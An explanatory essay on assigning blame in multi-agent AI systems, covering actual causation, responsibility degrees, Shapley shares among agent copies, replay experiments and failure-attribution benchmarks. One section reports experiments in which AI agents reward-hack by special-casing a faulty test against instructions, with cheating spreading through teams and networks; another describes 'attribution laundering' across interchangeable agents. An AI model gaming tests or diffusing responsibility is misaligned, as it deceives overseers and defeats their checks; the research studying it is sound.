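Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, which concerns the causes of a particular event rather than general tendencies such as smoking causing cancer. Halpern simplified the definition in the 2015 paper. It tests a suspected cause by changing it, as in the but-for test, while holding some other facts as they actually were.

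The investigator first writes a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. An event X = x is then an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is some alternative value x′, and some set of other variables W with actual values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, if X had been different and W had stayed as it was, φ would not have happened.
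3. X = x contains nothing unnecessary. Without this condition, throwing a rock and sneezing would count as a cause of the broken bottle.

If W is empty, this is just the but-for test.

For the deleted table, let pA, pB and pC be 1 if that copy sets out to delete the table, and let dA, dB and dC be 1 if the table actually goes because of that copy. B acts through S. Assume A would have acted before C. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the equations are:

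- dB = pB
- dA = pA ∧ ¬dB
- dC = pC ∧ ¬dB ∧ ¬dA
- table lost = dA ∨ dB ∨ dC

In fact, all three copies set out to delete the table, dB was 1, and dA and dC were 0. If pB is set to 0 while dA and dC are held at 0, the table survives, so B's plan is an actual cause. If pA is set to 0 instead, dB is still 1 and the table is lost whichever facts are held fixed, so A's plan is not a cause. The same is true of C's plan. S's command lies between B's plan and the loss, so it counts as a cause for the same reason.

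Most people would want this answer, but the test relies on a rather strange possibility to reach it. The engineers have to imagine that B does nothing and that A doesn't delete the table, even though A still intends to and nothing stands in its way. The defence is that only what actually happened should matter, and A never actually deleted anything. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, but defends this one as useful.

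In practice, the engineers need to know which copy made the deletion before they can write the model. If their log shows one deletion under a shared account, they can't tell whether dB or dA was 1. If it was dA, the same reasoning picks out A. If they leave out the d variables, the three copies look alike, and the definition counts the three plans together as the cause and none of them alone. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about the whole approach in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of agents. They say the approach presupposes a causal model and can't recover one from unreliable evidence.

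*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) tries to get the missing facts from signed messages. Each message between agents includes the effect its sender intended. Before running any counterfactual, the system checks whether that effect happened and contributed to the outcome, and it drops every command whose effect did not happen. It would drop a command from A that reached the database when the table was already gone.

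### Degrees of responsibility

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the three simultaneous approvals are jointly the cause, and each is only part of it. An older version of the definition lets the investigator change other facts as well as hold them fixed. Under that version each approval is a cause, because it would have been decisive if the other two copies had refused. The legal NESS test, which Halpern compares with the structural definition in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), gives a similar result. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, and each approval is sufficient alone.

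It seems odd, though, to treat one approval among a thousand just like a single decisive one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch first, and the degree falls to 1/6.

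If three copies approve an action that needs only one approval, two would have to refuse before the third became decisive, so each copy's degree of responsibility is 1/3. With 1,000 copies, it is 1/1,000.

These numbers add up to 1 in this case, but they generally don't, so they aren't shares of the blame. If S needed two approvals and got three, one refusal would make the other two approvals decisive, so each copy would get 1/2 and the total would be 3/2.

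A degree of responsibility is different from a probability of guilt. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. Each has a degree of *blame* of 1/10, which is the responsibility they could expect to have, given what they knew before firing. An engineer who assigns "a third" to each of three copies should say whether that means responsibility, blame or the probability of having sent the command. Better records could show which copy sent the command, but they wouldn't change the 1/3 responsibility of each of three copies that approved an action simultaneously.

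Degrees of responsibility also depend heavily on the model. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1 if the investigator may imagine Billy throwing and missing, and 1/2 if that is too unreasonable to consider. Likewise, B's degree is 1 if the engineers may hold fixed that A and C deleted nothing, and 1/3 if they have to imagine that A and C never planned to delete anything.

For copies, the common source makes this problem worse. The formula counts the variables that must be changed to make A's approval decisive, and so far the model of the three approvals hasn't included the note as a variable. If the note is added, one change is enough, because without the note the other copies would not approve, and A's approval would be decisive if A approved anyway. Each copy then gets 1/2, however many copies there are. With a thousand copies, adding this one variable raises each copy's degree of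 responsibility from 1/1,000 to 1/2, so the 1/1,000 figure is a poor reason for thinking that a copy hardly mattered.

Researchers building recent systems also disagree about whether the formula still applies under Halpern's revised definition. Du and Chen adapt it, and assign 1/2 each to two commands that would each have been sufficient alone. Sardianos and colleagues argue that it no longer applies, because k counts facts changed from their actual values and none are changed under the revised definition. They report how many agents' inaction had to be held fixed, but don't call this number a degree of responsibility. They also cite a study with human participants in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements.

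### Dividing the outcome into shares

For a number that does work as a share, the usual choice is the Shapley value, which economists developed for dividing the gains from cooperation. Imagine the agents joining a group one at a time, in random order. Each gets credit for whatever changes when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If N is the set of n agents and v(G) is the outcome that a group G produces, then agent i receives

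φᵢ = Σ [|G|! (n − |G| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(G ∪ {i}) − v(G)]

where the sum runs over every group G that doesn't contain i.

Suppose two copies of the company's agent and one contractor's agent all approve a deletion that needs only one approval. In each possible order of joining, whichever joins first gets all the credit. Each is first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3, which gives the company's agent 2/3 in total. If the company had run only one copy, or if its two copies counted as one agent, the company's agent and the contractor's would get 1/2 each. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives the same numbers for two sellers of identical data, one of whom offers the data twice.

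When one of n agents splits into k copies, it multiplies its total share by nk ÷ (n + k − 1), according to *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026). If the company runs eighteen copies against one contractor's agent, the company's share rises from 50% to 18/19, or about 95%.

Whether that is wrong depends on what the extra copies added. If every copy was bound to give the same answer, the second approval added nothing, and the contractor receives less blame only because somebody else ran a redundant process. But if each copy independently had a 50% chance of approving, running two raised the chance of at least one approval from 50% to 75%, so the company does seem to have contributed more.

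The Shapley value is hard to amend because it is the only rule that satisfies four attractive conditions. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) lists them: agents that always contribute equally get equal shares, the shares add up to the whole, an agent that never contributes gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two. *It Pays to Brag?* (2026) proves that the Shapley value remains the only such rule when the model includes results that could have happened but didn't. So anyone who wants to stop cloning from changing the shares has to give up one of these conditions or change who counts as an agent.

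The obvious change is to group the copies first. The Owen value, described in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), divides the outcome among groups and then among the members of each group. The company's two copies would get 1/4 each and the contractor's agent 1/2. This works well if everybody agrees on the groups, but the shares then depend on what is counted as one agent.

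Software could try to detect the groups from similar contributions. In one experiment in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, a data provider split into several false identities and gained a factor of 1.60 under the ordinary Shapley value. A rule that grouped providers by similarity raised the gain to 1.84 at one setting, because it wrongly merged independent providers into large groups and the false identities then took a bigger part of those groups' shares. A record of which saved state the operator started each instance from would be a much safer basis for grouping, since it doesn't depend on how alike two agents look.

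Another option is to change the formula. Han and colleagues compare the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which averages an agent's contribution over all groups of the other agents, giving each group equal weight. In the approval example, an agent contributes only when it joins an empty group. With two agents, each gets 1/2. If one of them is split into two copies, each of the three agents gets 1/4, so the two copies together still get 1/2.

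Han and colleagues call a rule robust if a player can't *increase* its total by replicating. That is sensible for payments, where everybody wants a larger share, but alarming for harm, where the shares are blame and the company wants a smaller one. Under this rule, the company could get a smaller share by making copies. With ten copies against one contractor's agent, the company's total is 10 ÷ 2¹⁰, or about 1%, and the contractor's agent gets about 0.1%.

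Sardianos and colleagues call this kind of evasion "attribution laundering": spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. Instead of dividing the harm, they compare the effect of removing all the agents with the effects of removing them one at a time:

residual = [v(all) − sum of v(each alone)] ÷ v(all)

Here v is the probability that removing those agents would have prevented the harm. Removing all four processes would have saved the company's table, but removing any one of them would not, so the residual is (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. If B and S had been the only processes, removing either would have saved it, and the residual would be (1 − 2) ÷ 1 = −1. A value near 1 means that the combination produced the harm and no single agent was decisive. I think this is more accurate than any division into thirds, though the engineers can't use it to decide which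 process to stop.

The Shapley value doesn't identify the cause either, because it measures what each group *could* have done. On Monday, A, B and C could each have got the table deleted (B with S's help), so A gets a share even though it deleted nothing.

### When agents react to one another

The examples so far treat each agent's decision as a fixed fact, but agents usually look at what others have done before they act. A, for example, left the table alone because it was already gone. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this kind of case. A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model in which several agents all choose an action at each step, each seeing only part of the situation.

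Halpern's definition can give the wrong answer here. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or the wine, and an assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the wine were still poisoned but the antidote were in the wine, the victim would live, so the definition counts putting the antidote in the water as a cause of death. But the assassin would have responded to that change by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died.

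Triantafyllou and colleagues propose looking at what each agent knew when it acted. They take a minimal set of actions that would have to be changed or held fixed to prevent the outcome. An action in the set is a cause if its agent would have had the same information in the imagined case where the outcome is prevented. Otherwise, the action is only a background condition.

For the deleted table, one such set contains B's instruction, A's inaction and C's inaction. B would have known the same things when it chose, but A and C would have found the table still there instead of gone. So B's instruction is the cause, and A's and C's inaction are background conditions. This agrees with Halpern's answer, but the reason is better because it explains why A's inaction shouldn't be treated like B's decision.

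Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game called Goofspiel to see how much the choice of definition matters. In games with up to 12 actions, the causes identified by Halpern's definition usually included at least two actions whose agents would have been in a different position, and those identified by the but-for test usually included at least three. Correcting for this and a related problem changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on how they were calculated. These differences arose in a card game with known rules, whereas investigators of a real incident would also have to work out how each agent chooses. The search for causes also soon requires a lot of computation, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a form of tree search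 to make it manageable.

Chockler and Halpern's formula for responsibility can give an agent a lower score because it had a backup plan. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass and would have poisoned it again later if the first attempt had not happened. The formula gives this assassin 1/2, but it gives 1 to an assassin with no second attempt planned. Being more determined to kill shouldn't reduce anyone's responsibility, so Triantafyllou and colleagues don't let an agent's own backup actions lower its score. With copies, the score then depends on whether they count as one agent. Suppose copy B acted, and copies A and C would each have done the same if it hadn't. B gets 1/3 if the copies are separate agents, but if all three are one agent, that agent gets 1.

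### Treating identical copies as one choice

Functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice, offers a reason for counting the copies as one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the theory's slogan as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." A decision function is the rule that turns an agent's situation into an action.

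The standard example, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that follows causal decision theory defects because it reasons that its action won't affect its twin's, and its twin does the same. An agent that follows functional decision theory cooperates because it treats both moves as the output of one function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a version of the game in which twins get 7 points each if they cooperate and 4 each if they defect.

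On this view, the choice by A, B and C to delete the table was one decision made in three places. If that decision had been different, no copy would have deleted the table, so the shared decision passes the but-for test. The same is true however many copies the company ran.

This theory is partly right. If a thousand copies approve a deletion for the same reason, it would be silly to treat that as a thousand small mistakes. But it is a theory of how to choose, so it isn't necessarily a good theory of what caused a past event. Stopping B at the last moment would not have stopped A. B's decision "affects" A's logically, not physically, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that the theory would need something like a formal account of logical causality, which the paper treats as missing.

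Real copies also stop being identical soon after they start. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* considers an opponent that matches the agent's choice only 80% of the time. If A and C each had an 80% chance of refraining whenever B did, independently of each other, both would refrain 64% of the time, and the table would be lost in the other 36%. The theory gives no obvious cut-off for when three similar decisions stop counting as one. The copies might also agree only because they all read the same note, in which case the engineers should correct the note and can leave the decision function alone.

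Even where the view works, it identifies what the copies had in common. Only B's version of the decision led to a command.

### Rerunning the saved state

Copying makes attribution harder, but it also lets the engineers run an experiment that nobody can do with people. They can rerun the saved state that produced A, B and C, both with and without the suspected cause, as they did with S when they tested B's instruction.

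Several recent tools look for causes by changing part of a run and replaying it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at one step of a recorded run and measures how much the outcome rates change. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with a slightly corrected version, reruns everything after it, and checks whether the failure becomes a success. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) replays a run with different agents removed and calculates Shapley values from the results.

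Suppose the company's engineers run 200 copies, each alone with its own copy of the database. They leave the note in for 100 and remove it for the other 100. These figures are invented:

| Version | Runs in which the copy deletes the table |
|---|---|
| With the note | 90 of 100 |
| Without the note | 10 of 100 |

The note raises the deletion rate by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. At least (90 − 10) ÷ 90, or 89%, of the deletions in the first group would not have happened without it. With 100 runs in each group, the true rates could plausibly be from 83% to 94% with the note and from 6% to 17% without it, but the effect is far too big to be chance.

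The engineers can now estimate what would happen with three copies, if each one's choice is independent of the others':

- With the note and all three copies, the table is lost with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%.
- With the note but without B, the probability is 1 − 0.1² = 99%.
- Without the note but with all three copies, it is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Removing B lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, while removing the note lowers it by almost 73. This matches the but-for result, and the engineers can use the numbers to decide what to repair. But correcting the note would still leave a 27% chance of losing the table.

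The engineers can measure B's own contribution by rerunning the case with the other agents' actions kept as recorded, as Sardianos and colleagues do. A and C deleted nothing in the original run, so the engineers stop them from deleting anything in the reruns. The table is then lost in about 90% of runs with B and in none without B.

But the engineers would get the same 90% for A if they stopped B and C instead. A is ruled out by the record that the table was lost because of B's instruction. If that fact is held fixed, the table is lost with or without A. A rerun can show what copies of this kind tend to do and measure the effect of a note or an instruction, but it can't show which of several identical copies acted on Monday, because they all have the same tendencies.

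Reruns also have ordinary experimental problems. Du and Chen distinguish systems that can repeat a run exactly, with fixed weights and controlled randomness, from commercial models accessed over the internet, where repeated runs support only a statistical conclusion. Sardianos and colleagues add that a search that finds no cause should be reported as having found none within its limits, which does not exonerate anyone.

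### When a cheat spreads through a group

With enough agents, investigators can measure causes very precisely and still be unable to name the agent responsible. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running six frontier models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test.

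When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, labelled accepted or rejected. The record was empty in the first round, but 33% cheated. According to Vaid, most of this came from a single line telling teams that a submission would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those whose records contained only honest work.

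Rejecting the cheat had a limited effect. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

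In one experiment, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. This is strong evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, but much weaker evidence about why any particular agent cheated. At least (96 − 44) ÷ 96, or 54%, of the cheaters in the exposed group cheated because of what they saw. Up to 46% might have cheated anyway, and the rates don't show which agents those were. An investigator could be more confident that exposure caused a particular GPT-4.1 agent to cheat. Its rate rose from 9% to 86%, so at least about 90% of the exposed cheaters would otherwise have followed the rule.

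Comparing the code may not show who copied whom. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, even after seeing a working cheat. The planted agent also wasn't responsible for all the cheating in the networks. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and in a separate experiment 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, even though they had seen no one cheat.

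Even if investigators knew that an agent had cheated because of the record, they might not be able to say whose entry was responsible. Every GPT-5.6 Luna agent cheated after seeing three accepted cheats, and 96% did after seeing only one. An agent that saw three would very probably have cheated after seeing any one of them, so each of the three teammates could truthfully say that its own example made almost no difference.

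## How accurately can automated methods find the agent and step at fault?

Rerunning a saved state helps only if engineers already suspect a cause, because they have to choose what to change. Finding a likely cause in a run of a hundred steps means reading a long trace closely, so researchers have built programs that take the trace of a failed multi-agent run and try to identify the agent and step responsible. On the most widely used test, the best methods now identify the right agent about 65% to 80% of the time, but the right step only a third to half of the time.

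### Two definitions of the step at fault

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's action at step t replaced by a correct one. The mistake is a "decisive error" if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0.

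A run can contain several decisive errors, and the answer is the earliest.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead for the earliest step after which every feasible way of continuing the run ends in failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) frames failure diagnosis similarly.

These definitions can give different answers. Suppose only B and S are working on the database, and the company has added a checking agent, V, which must search a year of logs before it approves any deletion. The trace reads:

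1. B loads the February note and writes that the table is unused.
2. B tells S to delete the table.
3. S writes the command and submits it to V.
4. V approves the command without searching the logs, and the database deletes the table.
5. S reports to B that the table is gone.
6. B tells the company that the job is finished.

Under the first definition, the answer is B at step 1, because the table would have survived if B had written that the note needed checking. Correcting V's approval would also have saved the table, but the approval came later. Under the second definition, the answer is V at step 4, because until then V could still have stopped the deletion. S wrote the command, but it isn't the answer under either definition.

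Both answers are useful, since the company could improve how B treats old notes and make V do its job. But a program that names B will be marked wrong on a test whose labels follow the second definition.

The second definition also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Models choose their words partly at random, so until the table is gone there is nearly always some possible continuation in which an agent prevents the deletion. Chen and colleagues therefore consider roles. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, they attribute the failure to the point where that agent misses it. If V's job had been only to check the command for typing errors, they would attribute the failure to B at step 1, even though every agent had done the same things.

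### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. For 126 of them, software assembled a new team of agents each time, and none of these runs lasted more than ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and lasted 5 to 130 steps. The agents were trying to answer practical questions by searching websites, reading files and running code.

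Three experts divided the runs among themselves and marked the agent and step at fault in each. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and then each expert checked another's labels to make sure they had applied the same standards.

The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the three experts based their labels on their own judgment of this, without making the correction and running the agents again. The title of a later paper, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), states the objection that attribution requires actually running the alternative.

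Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the faults. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and identified an agent and step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it picked the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake, then repeated this with the remaining steps until only one was left.

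The best accuracy was 53.5% for finding the agent at fault and 14.2% for finding the step. Choosing at random would find the agent 29% of the time and the step 19% of the time in the short runs, and 12% and 4% of the time in the long ones. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, but on the short runs it found the right step less often than random choice. In the longest runs, all three methods almost never found the right step.

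The methods were more reliable about the whole collection of runs than about any single run. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error in Magentic-One. A developer could use this result to decide which agent to improve. It also suggests that random choice is too easy a baseline, since always blaming the web-browsing agent would beat it.

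### Following an error through a graph

A log lists steps in order, but an error at step 40 may come from something an agent wrote at step 3. Some methods therefore start by working out which earlier steps each step used information from.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, EMFA. It starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and uses a language model to build a graph of the information each step relied on. It follows the graph backwards to collect every step that could have contributed to the failure. Then it goes forwards through those steps and marks where an error first appears, where other agents pass it on and where it is corrected.

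Agents can also fail by repeating something that doesn't work. No single piece of bad information explains these loops, so EMFA looks for them separately. It takes up to two candidates from the graph and up to two from the loops, then uses the model to judge whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. When several repairs would have worked, it applies written rules about responsibility, including one that distinguishes a plan's author from the agent that carried it out.

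In the six-step trace, EMFA would probably follow the deletion back through V's approval and S's command to B's claim about the table. Whether it then named B or V would depend partly on those rules, so its answer would reflect both what happened and its developers' view of who should have checked.

Both kinds of suspect help EMFA find the step at fault. Without the search for loops, its accuracy at this fell from 50% to 33% on the short runs.

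### Training a program to find the fault

Another approach is to train a program on failed runs whose faults are already known. Developers can create such runs by adding errors to successful ones.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on 3,208 runs. A text encoder turns each step into a list of numbers, which the network adjusts using the neighbouring steps. It treats earlier and later steps differently, because earlier steps help to show whether an action made sense and later ones show what followed from it. The network then builds a profile of each agent from that agent's steps and adds the profile back to those steps. Finally, it gives every agent and step a probability of being at fault.

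The program picks the most probable agent and the most probable step separately, so the two may not match. For example, it could name B as the agent and V's approval as the step.

On 790 new runs from the collection it was trained on, ASCon found the right agent 81% of the time and the right step 63% of the time. On Who&When, which it was not trained on, those figures fell to 46% and 20%. Random choice across all of Who&When would get about 24% and 14%, so much of what ASCon had learned was specific to its training collection.

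ASCon's probabilities still helped another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found the right step in 22% of the Who&When runs on its own and in 43% when it was also given those probabilities. Neither was very accurate alone, so they must have made different mistakes.

### Scoring steps without generating text

ASCon doesn't write an explanation, and neither does Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, whose method gives each step a single score:

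final score = ℓ + β × Δ + γ × b

Here ℓ comes from a small network that reads the whole sequence in both directions, and Δ measures how sharply the run changes at that step. The last term, b, depends only on position. For step t of a run with T steps,

b = −(t − 1) ÷ (T − 1).

The weights β and γ set how much the last two terms matter. The step with the highest final score is the answer.

In the six-step trace, b is 0 for B's first step and −0.6 for V's approval. With the weight Zhu and colleagues used for short runs, γ = 0.4, V's step loses 0.24 points and B's loses none. They included this term because early decisions often cause later errors. Removing it lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. But the term also favors the first definition. Under the second definition, it would lower the score of the correct answer here, V's approval.

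To get enough training data, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write new failed runs with different errors, 1,564 for the short type and 2,604 for the long. Trained on these runs, StepFinder found the step at fault in 30% of the short Who&When runs and 23% of the long ones. It took 0.61 seconds per short run, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest language-model method they tested.

The method may be more useful for giving engineers a shortlist of steps to change and rerun first. Its three highest-scoring steps included the step at fault in 60% of the short runs and 30% of the long ones.

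### Accuracy in 2026

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another graph method, CHIEF, and gives figures for FAMAS, which replays a failed task many times and looks for steps associated with failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives results from simply asking several recent models which agent and step were at fault.

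These are the results on Who&When, with accuracy for the agent first and the step second:

| Method | Short runs | Long runs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29%, 19% | 12%, 4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51%, 14% | 53%, 4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| StepFinder (step only) | 30% | 23% | Zhu and colleagues |
| CHIEF | 69%, 46% | 72%, 29% | Wang and colleagues |
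| EMFA | 67%, 50% | 74%, 33% | Liao and colleagues |
| FAMAS | 56%, 24% | 62%, 41% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 67%, 51% | 82%, 36% | Zheng and colleagues |

The top methods differ little in accuracy. On the long runs, EMFA identified two more steps correctly than CHIEF, out of 58. The percentages for Opus 5 are consistent with a test on only 28 long runs, in which case one more correct answer would have added 3.6 points.

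FAMAS had an advantage because it received the correct answer to each question. Giving CHIEF the answers also raised its accuracy at finding the step at fault, from 46% to 52% on the short runs. Engineers investigating an accident may have similar information, since they usually know what the agents should have done. But FAMAS used about 432,000 tokens on each long run, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of FAMAS or three other methods.

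Much of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from better models. EMFA ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and needed a graph, loops and rules to find 50% of the steps at fault in the short runs, while Opus 5 found 51% with just a prompt. EMFA found only about 40% with three newer open models, so its instructions may be unusually well suited to GPT-4o.

More complete traces help too. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the instructions and context they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably find the fault from such logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, with each agent's full input and a working copy of the system. A GPT-4o agent that could look through the full traces identified the agent at fault in 66% of cases and the step in 30%. When it could see only the outputs, the figures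 were 54% and 17%.

Rerunning the system helped less, raising accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30% to 33%. The program proposed up to three suspects, changed the input at each suspected step and checked whether the mistake went away over the next three steps. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many failures came from problems in the system's design, so one correction often wouldn't have made the whole task succeed. The test can therefore show that a step went wrong, but not that it caused the failure.

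### Information that models do not use in their answers

To find out why models do badly at this task, Zheng and colleagues also studied seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, whose internal activity they could examine directly.

They recorded that activity at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to separate faulty steps from the rest. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48% of the short runs and 29% of the long ones, compared with 14% and 7% for the best of three methods that prompted the model itself for an answer. The probe beat every prompting method for all seven models on both types of run.

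Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. To test whether a model could use the information, they examined its attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier text it draws on. Some heads concentrated on the faulty step, while others had more influence on the step number the model gave. They took a vote among the first group and added the result to the activity of the second. This method again beat every prompting method for all seven models, though it was usually less accurate than the probe. With it, Qwen 7B found the right step in 30% of the short runs and 11% of the long ones.

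"Knows" may be too strong. The probe was trained on labelled runs, while the prompted model had none. Faults in these runs tend to occur at certain steps and with certain agents, so the probe could have learned those patterns without detecting the error itself. Training another probe on only each step's position and agent name would help show whether it did. The attention heads are better evidence because they already attended to the faulty step, but the researchers also used labelled runs to choose them.

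Zheng and colleagues also say that larger models aren't consistently better, which is true among the seven small models they tested. But on the short runs, the five commercial models found 43% to 52% of the steps at fault, while the small ones found 8% to 22%.

### How much people agree

These scores measure agreement with human labels, so it matters how well people agree with one another. Chen and colleagues had three experienced developers label the TraceElephant runs and measured their agreement before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

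An alpha of 0.64 probably means the developers agreed about two-thirds of the time, if the calculation treated each step as a separate category. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, but long runs have so many steps that two people would rarely choose the same one by chance. GPT-4o, given the full trace, matched the final labels less than a third of the time, well short of human performance.

A high score also means less when people disagree about the right answer. In the six-step trace, one careful person might name B and another V. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information and keeps the different views instead of forcing a single label. That seems sensible when the experts disagree about who should have checked, but it is less helpful when one of them has misread the log.

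### What copies, shared memory and delegation change

The benchmarks are easier than the original deleted-table case, partly because Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, which gives every run a clear order. In the deleted-table case, A, B and C work at the same time. Software could sort their actions by time, but A might act just before B without B seeing what A did. If two copies approve a deletion at the same moment, neither approval came first.

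The methods also need a record of which agent took each step. Chen and colleagues' software finds agents' names in the text and gives each new name a number. If A, B and C all appear as "Database agent", the software records them as one agent. A program could then score 100% for naming the agent without helping the engineers find the right process.

StepFinder has a similar problem. It turns each agent's name into numbers and gives extra weight to connections between steps whose names are similar, so three copies with one name would look like a single agent. Giving each instance its own identifier would fix the labels, but the accuracy figures still wouldn't apply, because Who&When and TraceElephant mostly involve agents with different jobs, such as planning, browsing and writing code. Those differences help to show who made a mistake, but A, B and C have the same job.

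Looking for a single culprit creates another problem. The first definition is a but-for test, so it also fails when A and C have backup plans, and under it none of the three copies made a decisive error. Zhang and colleagues' version allows later actions to be adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that includes A's and C's actions, B's mistake becomes decisive again, but only because the test also corrects the other copies' mistakes.

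Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, change the definition for failures with several causes. If no single correction would have prevented the failure, they choose the one that would have reduced it most. To estimate this, they use a language model to simulate correcting the steps in order, and credit each step with how much closer in meaning its correction brings the result to the right answer. That makes sense when an answer can be partly right. But a table is either there or gone, so all the credit would go to the copy whose mistake came last, even if the three mistakes were identical.

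In one of its two modes, ASCon can identify several faulty agents and the type of mistake each made. Jiang and colleagues tested this mode on Aegis-Bench, a collection of runs covering 14 types of mistake, in which a run can have more than one faulty agent. ASCon's F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and agents wrongly blamed, was 86 out of 100 for finding the faulty agents but only 32 for matching each agent with the right mistake. In its other mode, which looks for the original fault, ASCon still identifies only one agent and one step.

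Naming several agents would be better than naming one in the case of A, B and C, since all three planned the deletion. But it wouldn't show which plan led to the loss, or whether the plans had a common source.

That source, the February note, predates the run, so the trace doesn't include the earliest step that could have been corrected to save the table. A program that has to choose a step will pick one from April, probably B's, and its answer will give no reason to look further back. Even a trace with every agent's full input would show only that B had loaded the note.

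Delegation can also leave the mistake out of the trace. If S had its own sub-agents and B received only a summary of their work, B's trace would have one step where S's had fifty. The program could then blame S for a sub-agent's mistake. Joining the traces would restore the missing steps but make the run longer and branched, and DCFA's developers warn that their method becomes less reliable on such runs.

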